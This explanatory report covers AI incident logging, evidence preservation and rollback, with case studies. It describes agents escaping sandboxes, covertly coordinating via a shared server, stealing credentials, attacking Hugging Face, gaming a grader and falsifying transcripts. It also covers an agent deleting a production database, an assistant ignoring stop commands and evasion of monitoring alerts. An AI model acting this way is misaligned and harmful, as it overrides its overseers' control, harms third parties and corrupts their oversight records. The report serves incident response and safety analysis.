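The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A refund assistant would probably not qualify. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. An operator can be either or both.

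The table gives the record-keeping duties as the EU adopted them in 2024:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation and related records for ten years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
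| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months, and inform the provider and the authorities of a serious incident |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover.

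Complying with Article 12 does not guarantee useful evidence. Zhao notes that the article requires logging but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A system could record every request for years and still omit the policy version. In September 2026, more detailed standards for AI logging were still pending, with an international one in final draft and a European one awaiting approval.

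The six-month minimum may also be too short. If a customer complains in September about a decision from January, the deployer may already have lawfully deleted the log. The duty also covers only logs under each company's control, so a deployer that rents a model can't assume it can get the provider's logs.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There are also outer limits, counted from the day it becomes aware of the incident:

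- **15 days** in most cases.
- **10 days** if someone has died.
- **Two days** for a widespread infringement of EU law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later. This is useful because 15 days is a short time to find a cause, especially if the logs belong to several companies.

The start date of Article 73 is open to interpretation. The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter, so read literally, it has applied since August 2, 2026. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the reporting duty will start later, in December 2027 and August 2028. This reading is more practical, because a provider can't easily report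 incidents in a legal category that does not apply yet.

Article 73(6) requires a provider that has reported an incident to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 repeats this limit, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

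The provider must inform the authorities but need not wait for their permission. It is less clear whether the limit covers a rollback meant only to stop further harm, since the text refers to investigations and also requires corrective action. A cautious provider would save a copy of the system, tell the authorities what it plans to change, and then make the change.

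## What should be saved before a rollback, and what can a rollback not undo?

When the shop discovers the refunds on Monday, its engineers will want to reload Thursday's version of the assistant at once. Reloading may overwrite the altered chat template, end the process that issued the refunds and discard any conversations still in the server's memory, all of which the investigators need. Every operator faces this conflict between restoring a system quickly and preserving evidence, and Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act addresses it for high-risk systems.

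The simplest solution is to start Thursday's version on new servers and send customers there. The engineers can then disconnect the old servers from the network and leave them running, so nothing overwrites the evidence. If the operator doesn't have enough spare hardware to do this for a large model, the team has to copy the running version before replacing it.

### Whether to copy or contain first

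If the refunds have already stopped, the team has time to copy everything first:

1. Pause automatic deletion, scheduled updates and restarts.
2. Copy whatever a restart would erase, such as the server's memory, open conversations and temporary files.
3. Copy the model folder, prompt, refund policy, tool definitions, permissions, document store, search index, logs and any long-term memory the assistant keeps.
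4. Compute digests of the copies and move them to storage that the assistant's accounts can't change.
5. Roll back and check the result.

If the refunds are continuing, the team should suspend the assistant's payment credential before copying anything. This stops both the assistant and anyone who has stolen the credential, without changing the model or the prompt. The team should record the time of the suspension, because any later refund must have come through some other route.

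An agent may keep running after it is told to stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an email assistant that deleted more than 200 messages. Its owner repeatedly sent it stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to end the process from her computer.

Sometimes the only way to stop the harm destroys evidence. If the assistant is sending customers' addresses to strangers and the engineers can stop it only by shutting down the server, they should do so and record what evidence they lost.

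### What the shop can put back

| Item | What the operator can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Reload the earlier files, if someone kept them | Answers the model has already given |
| Prompts and policies | Reload the earlier text | Decisions made under the replacement |
| Permissions | Restore the earlier access rules | Anything people or agents did with the wider access |
| Document store | Restore the earlier documents and index | Copies in caches and in the agent's memory |
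| Database | Restore a backup or reverse individual changes | Data that nobody backed up |
| Sent messages | Delete the stored copy, send a correction | What the recipients read or copied |
| Payments | Ask for the money back | Fees, delays and recipients who refuse |
| Leaked credentials | Revoke them | Whatever a thief has already done or taken |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A private draft can meet all three, but an email to a customer fails the last one as soon as it arrives.

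They also classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 irreversible at their broadest use. These ratings are preliminary. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, left only 75 unchanged, and moved most of the others to a more severe class.

Restoring an entire file or database can also destroy legitimate work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it, and then restored the original. The later edit was lost in all eight tests. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

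If the shop restored Thursday's order database on Monday, it would lose every genuine order from the weekend. It would do better to load the backup into a separate database, compare it with the current one and correct only the affected orders.

### Compensating actions

A compensating action offsets an effect that nobody can reverse. If the assistant wrongly refunded $80, the shop can ask the customer to pay it back. Repayment may balance the accounts, but the customer has still received and spent the money, and may be annoyed enough to shop elsewhere.

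*POLAR* (2026) traces the idea to Sagas, a 1987 design from database research that divides a long piece of work into steps and gives each step a compensating action to counter it. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order, because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If the assistant opened a store-credit account and then paid a refund into it, the shop has to recover the money before it closes the account.

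Compensation may need several actions. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that posted a spreadsheet of employee data in a company's public chat channel. The agent then deleted the message, checked who still had access to the file, shared it in the right channel and notified the people concerned of the error. These steps could not undo the disclosure to anyone who had already read the spreadsheet.

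### Why old weights do not bring back the old system

Suppose the shop reloads Thursday's model folder but leaves Friday's prompt, refund policy and document index in place. Customers then get a combination that has never run before. If the fault was in the policy, the refunds will continue. If the refunds stop, it may be because the old model follows the faulty prompt less closely.

Some components work only with matching versions of others. A document index often stores each passage as a list of numbers computed by a separate model. If the shop changed that model on Friday and restores only the old index, the search software will compare incompatible numbers and may retrieve the wrong policy.

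According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a full recovery package may include the earlier configuration, tool and API versions, feature flags, routing, and details of compatible memory formats. Operators should save these together when they approve a release, because assembling them during an incident is slow and error-prone.

Shah and Kathrotia note that removing messages from an agent's conversation does not undo a file change or a request to another company. The removed messages may also remain in the session history, the agent's long-term memory or the model server's saved state, and influence the agent again.

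The operator should keep an exact copy of each old version rather than rely on recreating it. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) changed the prompt of an airline support agent and then tried to undo it. With a saved copy, the agent's results matched the original's as closely as two runs of the unchanged agent matched each other. When an automated process had to write the undo, the share of tasks with the same result fell 16 percentage points below that level. Even exact restoration could not help simulated customers who had already been affected, since 17% of task outcomes had changed, beyond normal variation, while the new prompts were live.

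### A rollback record for the refund incident

The record below is fictional and uses the shop's two servers. Its digests are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident and reason | Assistant refunding orders older than 30 days |
| Containment | Payment credential suspended Monday 09:12 UTC |
| People | Requested by R. Lind, approved by T. Osei |
| Time and method | Monday 10:40 to 10:52 UTC, deployment job 5518 |
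| Scope | Servers A and B, all customers |
| Versions replaced | Model b85d31ce, prompt 3e9046aa, policy 12, index 6b20f1d8 |
| Versions restored | Model 0f6ac481, prompt d417c2e8, policy 11, index 94ae703c |
| Snapshot | Taken 09:35 to 10:20 UTC, digest 2c8be615, in the security team's read-only storage |
| Evidence lost | Open conversations on server B, which restarted at 09:20 |
| Left unchanged | Order database, assistant's long-term memory |
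| Effects outside the system | Refunds already paid, confirmation emails already sent |
| Checks | Digests match on both servers; test refund for order 4471 refused |

The entry for lost evidence is easy to leave out because it is embarrassing. Without it, an investigator may conclude that server B had no open conversations, when in fact the restart erased them.

The shop replaced the model, prompt, policy and index all at once. That is reasonable in an emergency, but it means investigators can't identify the cause just from the fact that the refunds stopped. With the snapshot, they can start from the restored version on an isolated server with a fake payment system and bring back the replaced items one at a time. If no single item reproduces the fault, they can try combinations.

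The team can use "Left unchanged" to decide where to look if the refunds begin again. If the restored versions are still running at that point, the assistant's long-term memory becomes a more likely cause.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On February 26, 2026 Claude Code deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people learning data engineering and machine learning. The platform's database held two and a half years of student work. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the deletion in his newsletter (alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*) and in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

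Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a state file. He had left that file on his old laptop when he moved to a new one, so Terraform behaved as though the platform did not exist. It planned to create about a hundred resources where he expected five or six. The agent began creating them because he had turned off its permission checks.

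Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to this setup mistake on the new laptop. The mistake explains the duplicate resources, but not how the agent deleted the real ones. Terraform's destroy command removes only what the state file lists, and the new state file did not list the production database.

Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied an archive from his old laptop, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder. This replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the entire production system. The agent then suggested deleting everything with a single Terraform command. Grigorev had not noticed the swap and let it proceed.

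The missing file therefore started the chain of events, and its return made the command destructive. Checking the state file's digest or reading Terraform's list of resources to delete would have revealed the change.

The database's automatic snapshots disappeared with it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, still showed a log entry for that day's 2 AM backup, but the backup was gone from Grigorev's account. He paid for a higher level of support, and AWS found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The data in the Replit deletion also turned out to be recoverable after the user had reason to think it was lost.

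Grigorev found 1,943,200 rows in the main table of answers and saw that the homework was back. These checks show that the recovery largely worked, but not that it was complete. A snapshot from 2 AM would lack anything students submitted between then and the deletion at about 11 PM, and neither account mentions a check for missing submissions.

He has since moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and begun keeping backups outside Terraform's control. Every night a script creates a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. This nightly restore is the most useful change for recovery, because it tests whether a backup can be restored before anyone needs it. According to the newsletter, agents no longer run Terraform commands for him.

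### The change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to unrelated answers on X. Its developer, xAI, said in a statement that VentureBeat reproduces in full that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 AM PST on May 14. The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review process. xAI reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

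xAI's statement identifies when the change was made and which artifact was changed, so the company presumably had a record of it. xAI did not publish the altered text or name the person who changed it. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that the company also did not explain how that person had such access or why nobody noticed at first. A Grok reply to a user attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's reply is not evidence of who edited its prompt.

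The time xAI published, 3:15 AM PST, is slightly ambiguous because California was on daylight time in May. It would be 11:15 UTC if the label is right and 10:15 UTC if xAI meant local time. To compare the statement with Grok's posts, an outsider would need to know which time is meant, so a rollback record should use UTC.

Outsiders had learned more from a similar incident in February 2025 because users could see Grok's prompt. Users found an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI co-founder confirmed that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and the company reverted the change.

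After the May incident, xAI began publishing its prompts on GitHub and promised further checks on prompt changes and a 24-hour monitoring team. In July xAI blamed antisemitic answers on a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people, but the programmer Simon Willison found that the line was missing from the published history. He attributed the gap to xAI publishing its prompts by hand.

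xAI was still releasing prompts regularly that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). A published prompt is useful for comparison, but it does not prove which version was answering users.

### How well undo systems for agents work

Many agent programs can save a checkpoint and return to it after an error. The checkpoint covers the agent's conversation and sometimes the files on its computer, but not other companies' systems. If an agent makes a payment and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, the payment still stands, but the restored conversation has no record of it.

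*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that sent money through a simulated bank, crashed and returned to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent then repeated the transfer with a new reference number, so the bank treated it as a separate payment. The duplicate payment occurred in all 10 trials with a checkpoint and in none of the 10 without one.

A rollback can also restore a single-use approval that has already been used. In two trials, the restored agent used an approval a second time, and the server accepted it because the server checked only the signature. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt. Zheng and colleagues propose logging each irreversible action outside the agent and comparing new requests with that log after a restore, but they had not yet built the system.

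*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover when a tool call fails. Despite its name, the benchmark mostly tests whether an agent can finish a task correctly without repeating an action, not whether it can reverse one. In the main experiment, two small open-weight models completed 84% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When the researchers let each change succeed but blocked the confirmation, the agents recovered in 47% of the cases they could normally complete.

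A further experiment with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 varied the moment of failure in four workflows. The table gives the share of normally completed tasks in which the agents recovered:

| Agent's response | Failure before the change | Failure partway through | Change made, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key that identifies the request | 77% | 0% | 46% |
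| Check what happened, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

A request key helps only if the receiving server uses it to recognise repeats. Across 12 test workflows, the two models recovered in 33% of cases when only some servers did this, and in 97% when all did. The shop can't add this check to its payment company's system, so it should find out whether the system already has it before letting an agent retry refunds.

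Failures partway through an operation were the hardest because the system was in neither its old state nor its new one. Checking first rescued only one of the four workflows. In another, a lock file left by the interrupted operation blocked the agent.

Researchers often leave the least reversible actions out of their tests. Sah and colleagues did not test checkpoints across the benchmark, partly because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote cloud or payment service. *PrecogUI* (2026), which evaluates recovery in agents that operate apps, excludes purchases and sent messages, so its recovery figures do not apply to a refund assistant.

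Some newer systems combine checkpoints with compensation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, which takes a snapshot of local files and records a compensating action for each remote change. A rollback restores the files and runs those actions. The design is sensible, but it can undo a remote change only if a compensating action exists and succeeds.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 50 computer tasks in which harm has already happened and the agent must repair it. They report which repairs people preferred, not a success rate. Agents that chose among ten plans using a model trained on human preferences beat ordinary agents in an estimated 67% of comparisons. People often disagreed about which plan was better, so an operator should decide in advance whether speed or thoroughness matters more.

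### Checking that the rollback worked

The shop should first check the digests of everything each server has loaded, not just the model, against the rollback record. A server that missed the update could keep issuing refunds while the other behaves correctly.

Next, if a thief may have seen the payment key, the shop has to issue a new one, revoke the old one and confirm that the payment system rejects it. The rollback can undermine this step, because Thursday's configuration may contain the old key. Restoring a backup can also make credentials work again when they shouldn't. Zheng and colleagues cite a report about HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot.

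The team should then search caches, container images, the assistant's memory and recent backups for the digests of the replaced files. Every backup since Friday evening may contain the altered template, and a server that restarts next month could load it again. Investigators may still need those copies, so the team should label them and block their use, not delete them.

Finally, the team should repeat the test that showed the fault on both the saved version and the restored one. For order 4471, they would send each version the customer's original messages and attachment, with Saturday's date, using a fake payment system. If the saved version does not reproduce the fault, a clean result from the restored version is very weak evidence that the rollback fixed it.

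One clean run does not show that the fault is gone, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If the saved version issues the bad refund in 20% of runs, a version with the same fault would pass ten independent runs about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) and 20 runs about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). The team should run the saved version first to estimate how often the fault occurs, then decide how many clean runs it needs.

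The tests should also include refunds the shop does owe, since an assistant that refuses every refund would pass the first test. Waghmare and Sufi recommend checking that legitimate later changes survived. For the shop, this means comparing the weekend's genuine orders with the payment company's records.

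## What did the investigations of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion find?

On July 6, 2026, OpenAI rebuilt an internal server that its AI agents had taken over. Within two days, agents were using the rebuilt server to reach the internet, and by July 11 they were running commands inside Hugging Face. Each company had part of the evidence, and at first neither knew they were investigating the same event.

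Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. OpenAI acknowledged its agents' part on July 21 and released a technical report on August 26. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

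### How a test became an intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block such work in its commercial products. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

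Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no direct internet access. The agents installed software through OpenAI's copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches software packages and stores them for reuse. Agents in different sandboxes were not supposed to communicate, but they shared an Artifactory server and began leaving notes on it. Between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way.

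On July 8 agents got past OpenAI's network restrictions through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. They then took over a code-testing application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base outside OpenAI. On July 11 they entered Hugging Face through its system for processing datasets. About 700 agents took part in that attack.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym.

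Many of the agents had a task they could not complete. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board.

The investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for. Hugging Face and OpenAI describe an attempt to steal the solutions. METR concludes that the agents mainly sought information about the automated scorer, because many had decided that their tasks were impossible and expected the scorer to reject an answer they had not earned. OpenAI's scorer did not make that check. METR's explanation is more convincing than Hugging Face's, because METR could read the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer their purpose from their actions.

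Some outside evidence supports METR. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an analysis by a threat-intelligence team, describes files that the agents left in two public repositories. The files included a copied record of an earlier security evaluation, with the checker's feedback, and a tool that searched for the name of the group behind a grading service. But the team also found tools for searching stored disk backups and opening a database, which don't easily fit a search for clues about a test.

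### A hostile dataset and a replaced image

Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload. The agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in this process. At 04:38 UTC on July 11, one dataset made a worker return its own configuration, including credentials. At 16:07, another dataset made a worker run a command. Hugging Face has since closed the routes that let a dataset run code.

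A dataset is easy to overlook as a source of hostile code. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that dataset-processing systems get almost no security scrutiny because teams treat them as plumbing. This is one practitioner's impression, but it is consistent with this intrusion, in which a worker that processed strangers' files could reach production credentials.

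Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. OpenAI later reported that on July 13 agents changed a private source-code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, which triggered an automated build job. The proposed change never reached a release. The two findings are compatible, but the July 16 disclosure did not reveal that the agents had altered any source code.

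Beginning on July 9, agents also replaced a trusted CyberGym container image in OpenAI's Artifactory cache with their own, under the same name. If OpenAI's systems had then started a test machine from that name, it could have run the agents' image. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any workload had downloaded or run the agents' image.

METR's findings are consistent with this. It saw agents place altered test programs in the cache but never saw them get Artifactory to serve one. However, checking OpenAI's claims was outside METR's remit, and agents had administrator access to Artifactory on July 13 and July 19, so Artifactory's logs from those days are weaker evidence than usual. Requesting the image by digest would have removed much of the doubt.

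### Shared credentials and exposed tokens

OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential. It was meant for installing packages, but it also let agents store files that other agents could read. Agents used this access to build the first message board in May, without exploiting any flaw. On June 26, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into administrator access. Like the shop's shared payment key, such a credential does not show which holder used it.

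The agents got into Hugging Face using credentials that were already public. On July 10 an agent found 14 user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access to Hugging Face's platform and posted them on the message board. Agents had been using exposed Hugging Face tokens since May 13, although OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected with the July intrusion.

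An agent used a user token to upload a dataset, as any customer could. The greater damage came from the processing workers' access, because credentials on those machines led to others, including one for Hugging Face's private network and one for its code repositories. The security company's scanner in Anthropic's PyPI incident had a similar weakness.

Narrower permissions blocked some attempts to gain wider access. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a temporary credential from a processing machine, but it covered only that machine and the programs on it. When the agent requested the wider system's stored secrets, the system denied the request. Other agents got further because they had found credentials with broader permissions.

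### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity before July 8. OpenAI's account gives the following sequence:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw the message board in use and forbidden internet access | No response described |
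| June 26 to 27 | Gained administrator access and probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4 to 5 | Used Artifactory so heavily that it failed | Responders found an unauthorised account and plug-ins that could run commands | Took the server offline and rebuilt it |

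The alert of June 27 was the clearest missed chance to intervene. Responders had worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, which was most of what they needed to know. But the advice was to let the run continue, and agents kept their administrator access for another week.

The leaders responsible for incident response at OpenAI still did not know about the message board or understand its significance when the company rebuilt the compromised server in July. OpenAI now says that this kind of behaviour does not always fit its categories for safety and security incidents, and that it is defining who must join the response and who can stop an evaluation.

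News reports have simplified this history. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run, but in OpenAI's own account, the recorded decision not to stop a run came a month later. OpenAI staff had also seen parts of the agents' activity at least three times, although *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Indian Express, says the agents worked for two months without anyone realising.

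OpenAI has since extended a system in which one model reads another's written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of trouble. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate itself, with hindsight. An alert alone would not have been enough, because the team received one on June 27. The more useful change may be a new rule that staff should pause the activity behind a serious alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

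### Why the rebuild did not last

On July 5, OpenAI's responders took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A new server was running at 01:16 UTC on July 6. It no longer gave new workloads the shared credential, and it blocked the requests that agents had used to become administrators. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog.

Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed later that day. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, an agent reached a public website.

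The rebuild had closed the known routes, but Artifactory still connected the sandboxes to the outside world, and the agents found another flaw in it. They also set up a new message board that afternoon. Removing the shared credential did not prevent this, because the minimal permissions needed to install packages also allowed the agents to leave messages.

The rebuild also left the models unchanged. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could use the message board and reach the internet through Artifactory. Its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvised communication and for probing their surroundings. The same model therefore returned to the same kind of task with the habits that had caused the trouble. To remove those habits, OpenAI would have needed to restore an earlier checkpoint or train the model further.

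On July 13 agents took the key that Artifactory used to sign its access credentials and left it, along with code for using it, in a part of the cache that anyone on the system could read. OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft, so it had no reason to replace the key. On July 19 agents running a different internal model found the key and code and made themselves a new administrator credential. This did not require any program to keep running on the server between those dates.

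A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 that day, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 entries from OpenAI's store of secrets and took control of the machine Artifactory ran on. In the second recovery, which was much broader than the first, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from that research environment and stopped all use of the research model.

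### How Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions

Hugging Face first detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts its security alerts. To find out what the intruder had done, investigators combined Hugging Face's own logs, which covered its processing workers and other systems, with some of the agents' logs. The team had recovered the agents' logs while stopping the attack, from the Modal customer's application that the agents used as their outside base. With both sets of logs, the team could match a command from the agents with its effect on Hugging Face's systems.

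The result was a sequence of about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, running from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. Hugging Face's interactive replay puts the total at 17,613 and shows a spike on July 11, the date OpenAI gives for the break-in.

The figure covers more than actions against Hugging Face, because it includes activity on the outside base, which began two days before the first dataset got through. It also omits part of the campaign, because the team recovered only some of the agents' logs and had no access to what happened inside OpenAI.

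Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers, which also kept stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimates that it reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of the usual days. It advises other operators to choose and test an open-weight model they can run on their own servers before an incident.

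GLM-5.2 also helped decipher most of the agents' encrypted files. But the command logs did not show which model had issued the commands. On July 16 Hugging Face suggested that the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both suggestions were wrong, and nothing in the evidence it had published by then indicated a test at another AI company.

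The threat-intelligence team's files provide a partial check on this reconstruction because they came from neither company's logs. The team catalogued 544 objects from the two public repositories and retrieved 510. The objects were uploaded over about eight and a half hours, starting on the evening of July 11, when the agents were extending their access. The team could follow parts of the attack in that period command by command, but the files cover only a fraction of even that day's activity.

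For hours, the repositories also exposed a working cloud credential and a database password with no expiry date, which any visitor could have copied. Hugging Face had sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where subscribers could still obtain them afterwards. This preserved the evidence outside both companies' control, but it also made the credentials available to more people.

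### How two investigations became one

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came two days later, but its staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.

The connection came from files in an exposed account on a third company's storage service, where the agents had been keeping stolen credentials and tools. OpenAI, which calls this company Organization 1, preserved the files, and on July 20 its responders found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced.

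Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same. In its report, OpenAI more cautiously treats the match as showing only that a connection was possible. Hugging Face then reported finding the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account in its evidence.

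OpenAI was right to want more evidence than matching credentials. Two unrelated attackers can hold the same credential, especially when so many were publicly accessible. The hostname is stronger evidence because an unconnected attacker would have had little reason to use OpenAI's internal server. Together, the hostname and the storage account made a coincidence unlikely.

The match came a week after the agents' last recorded action against Hugging Face. It depended on OpenAI preserving the files in the storage account before removing them from public view, and on someone contacting the other victim. If responders had just deleted the stolen credentials, they could have lost the evidence that explained both cases.

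### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI invited two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, to study the agents' behaviour at its offices. The first visit lasted two days at the end of July. They returned twice in August, for a total of six days. They relied mainly on the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

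The extra visits changed the findings. During the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, some of which were already in the first set. METR did not learn until its last visit that a term it had taken for a phase of the agents' plan was the name of an agent.

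To test how complete the evidence was, METR chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. But parts of many transcripts were missing, often because a sandbox had reset, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had also exchanged some information through other services, which the collection did not cover.

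Agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, however, reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and neither account explains the difference.

Agents could also have altered the message board records, because they had regained administrator access to the server on July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the records. METR thinks this is unlikely, and it saw agents try and fail to delete messages during the week it studied, but it had no transcripts from July 19 to check. The storage that OpenAI preserved on July 5 cannot be used to check the records either, because this message board did not exist until July 8.

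The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each, too much to read in six days, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. This cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. The model made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of one early chart, and it described an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious.

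GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used in its analysis, had also taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but acknowledges that it might have missed one. Hugging Face's reconstruction also depended on a language model, GLM-5.2, which had no role in the intrusion. This reliance on models matters little for counts and dates that agree across the companies' logs, but it matters more for METR's account of the agents' motives, because a model often chose which passages the researchers read.

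### Was the inquiry independent?

OpenAI set the terms of METR's review and chose the period it covered, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. METR could not run the research model, and it did not assess the earlier warnings, OpenAI's response, its planned fixes or the compromise of its own systems on July 19. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report and limited it to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

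Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, which was part of the collaboration, told the New York Times that the inquiry had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He considers the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, argued that nuclear and aviation companies also have secrets to protect but give outsiders access.

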